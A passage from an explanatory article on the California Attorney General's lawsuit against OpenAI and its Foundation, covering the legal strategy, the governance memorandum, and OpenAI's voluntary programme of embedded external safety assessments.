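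On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about a voluntary programme that lets Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The post addresses the same weakness as the lawsuit, though it isn't a reply to it. OpenAI had also written to California's governor after the attack asking for stricter rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls.

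Bonta's lawyers don't mention the 2025 memorandum or the safety committee in the complaint's introduction, and neither law in its heading concerns charities. Bonta's reasons were probably practical. The memorandum sets no penalties and binds only the Foundation, whereas the laws he chose apply directly to the company. He could still bring a separate case over the memorandum. The unfair competition law also lets him rely on breaches of other laws, so OpenAI's duties as a charity could come up later.

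If his account of the subpoenas is accurate, the regular meetings with OpenAI that the memorandum guarantees did not get him the information he wanted either. Because he also sued the Foundation, any fine it had to pay would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

To show that the danger is urgent, the California Attorney General's Office quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano used exactly the same words in what he wrote when he became a director of the Foundation.

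Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was less than three weeks old in early December.

OpenAI was then still private, and ten state attorneys general had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's business dealings before any sale of OpenAI shares to the public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the safety committee's contract with the company will remain in force after the sale.
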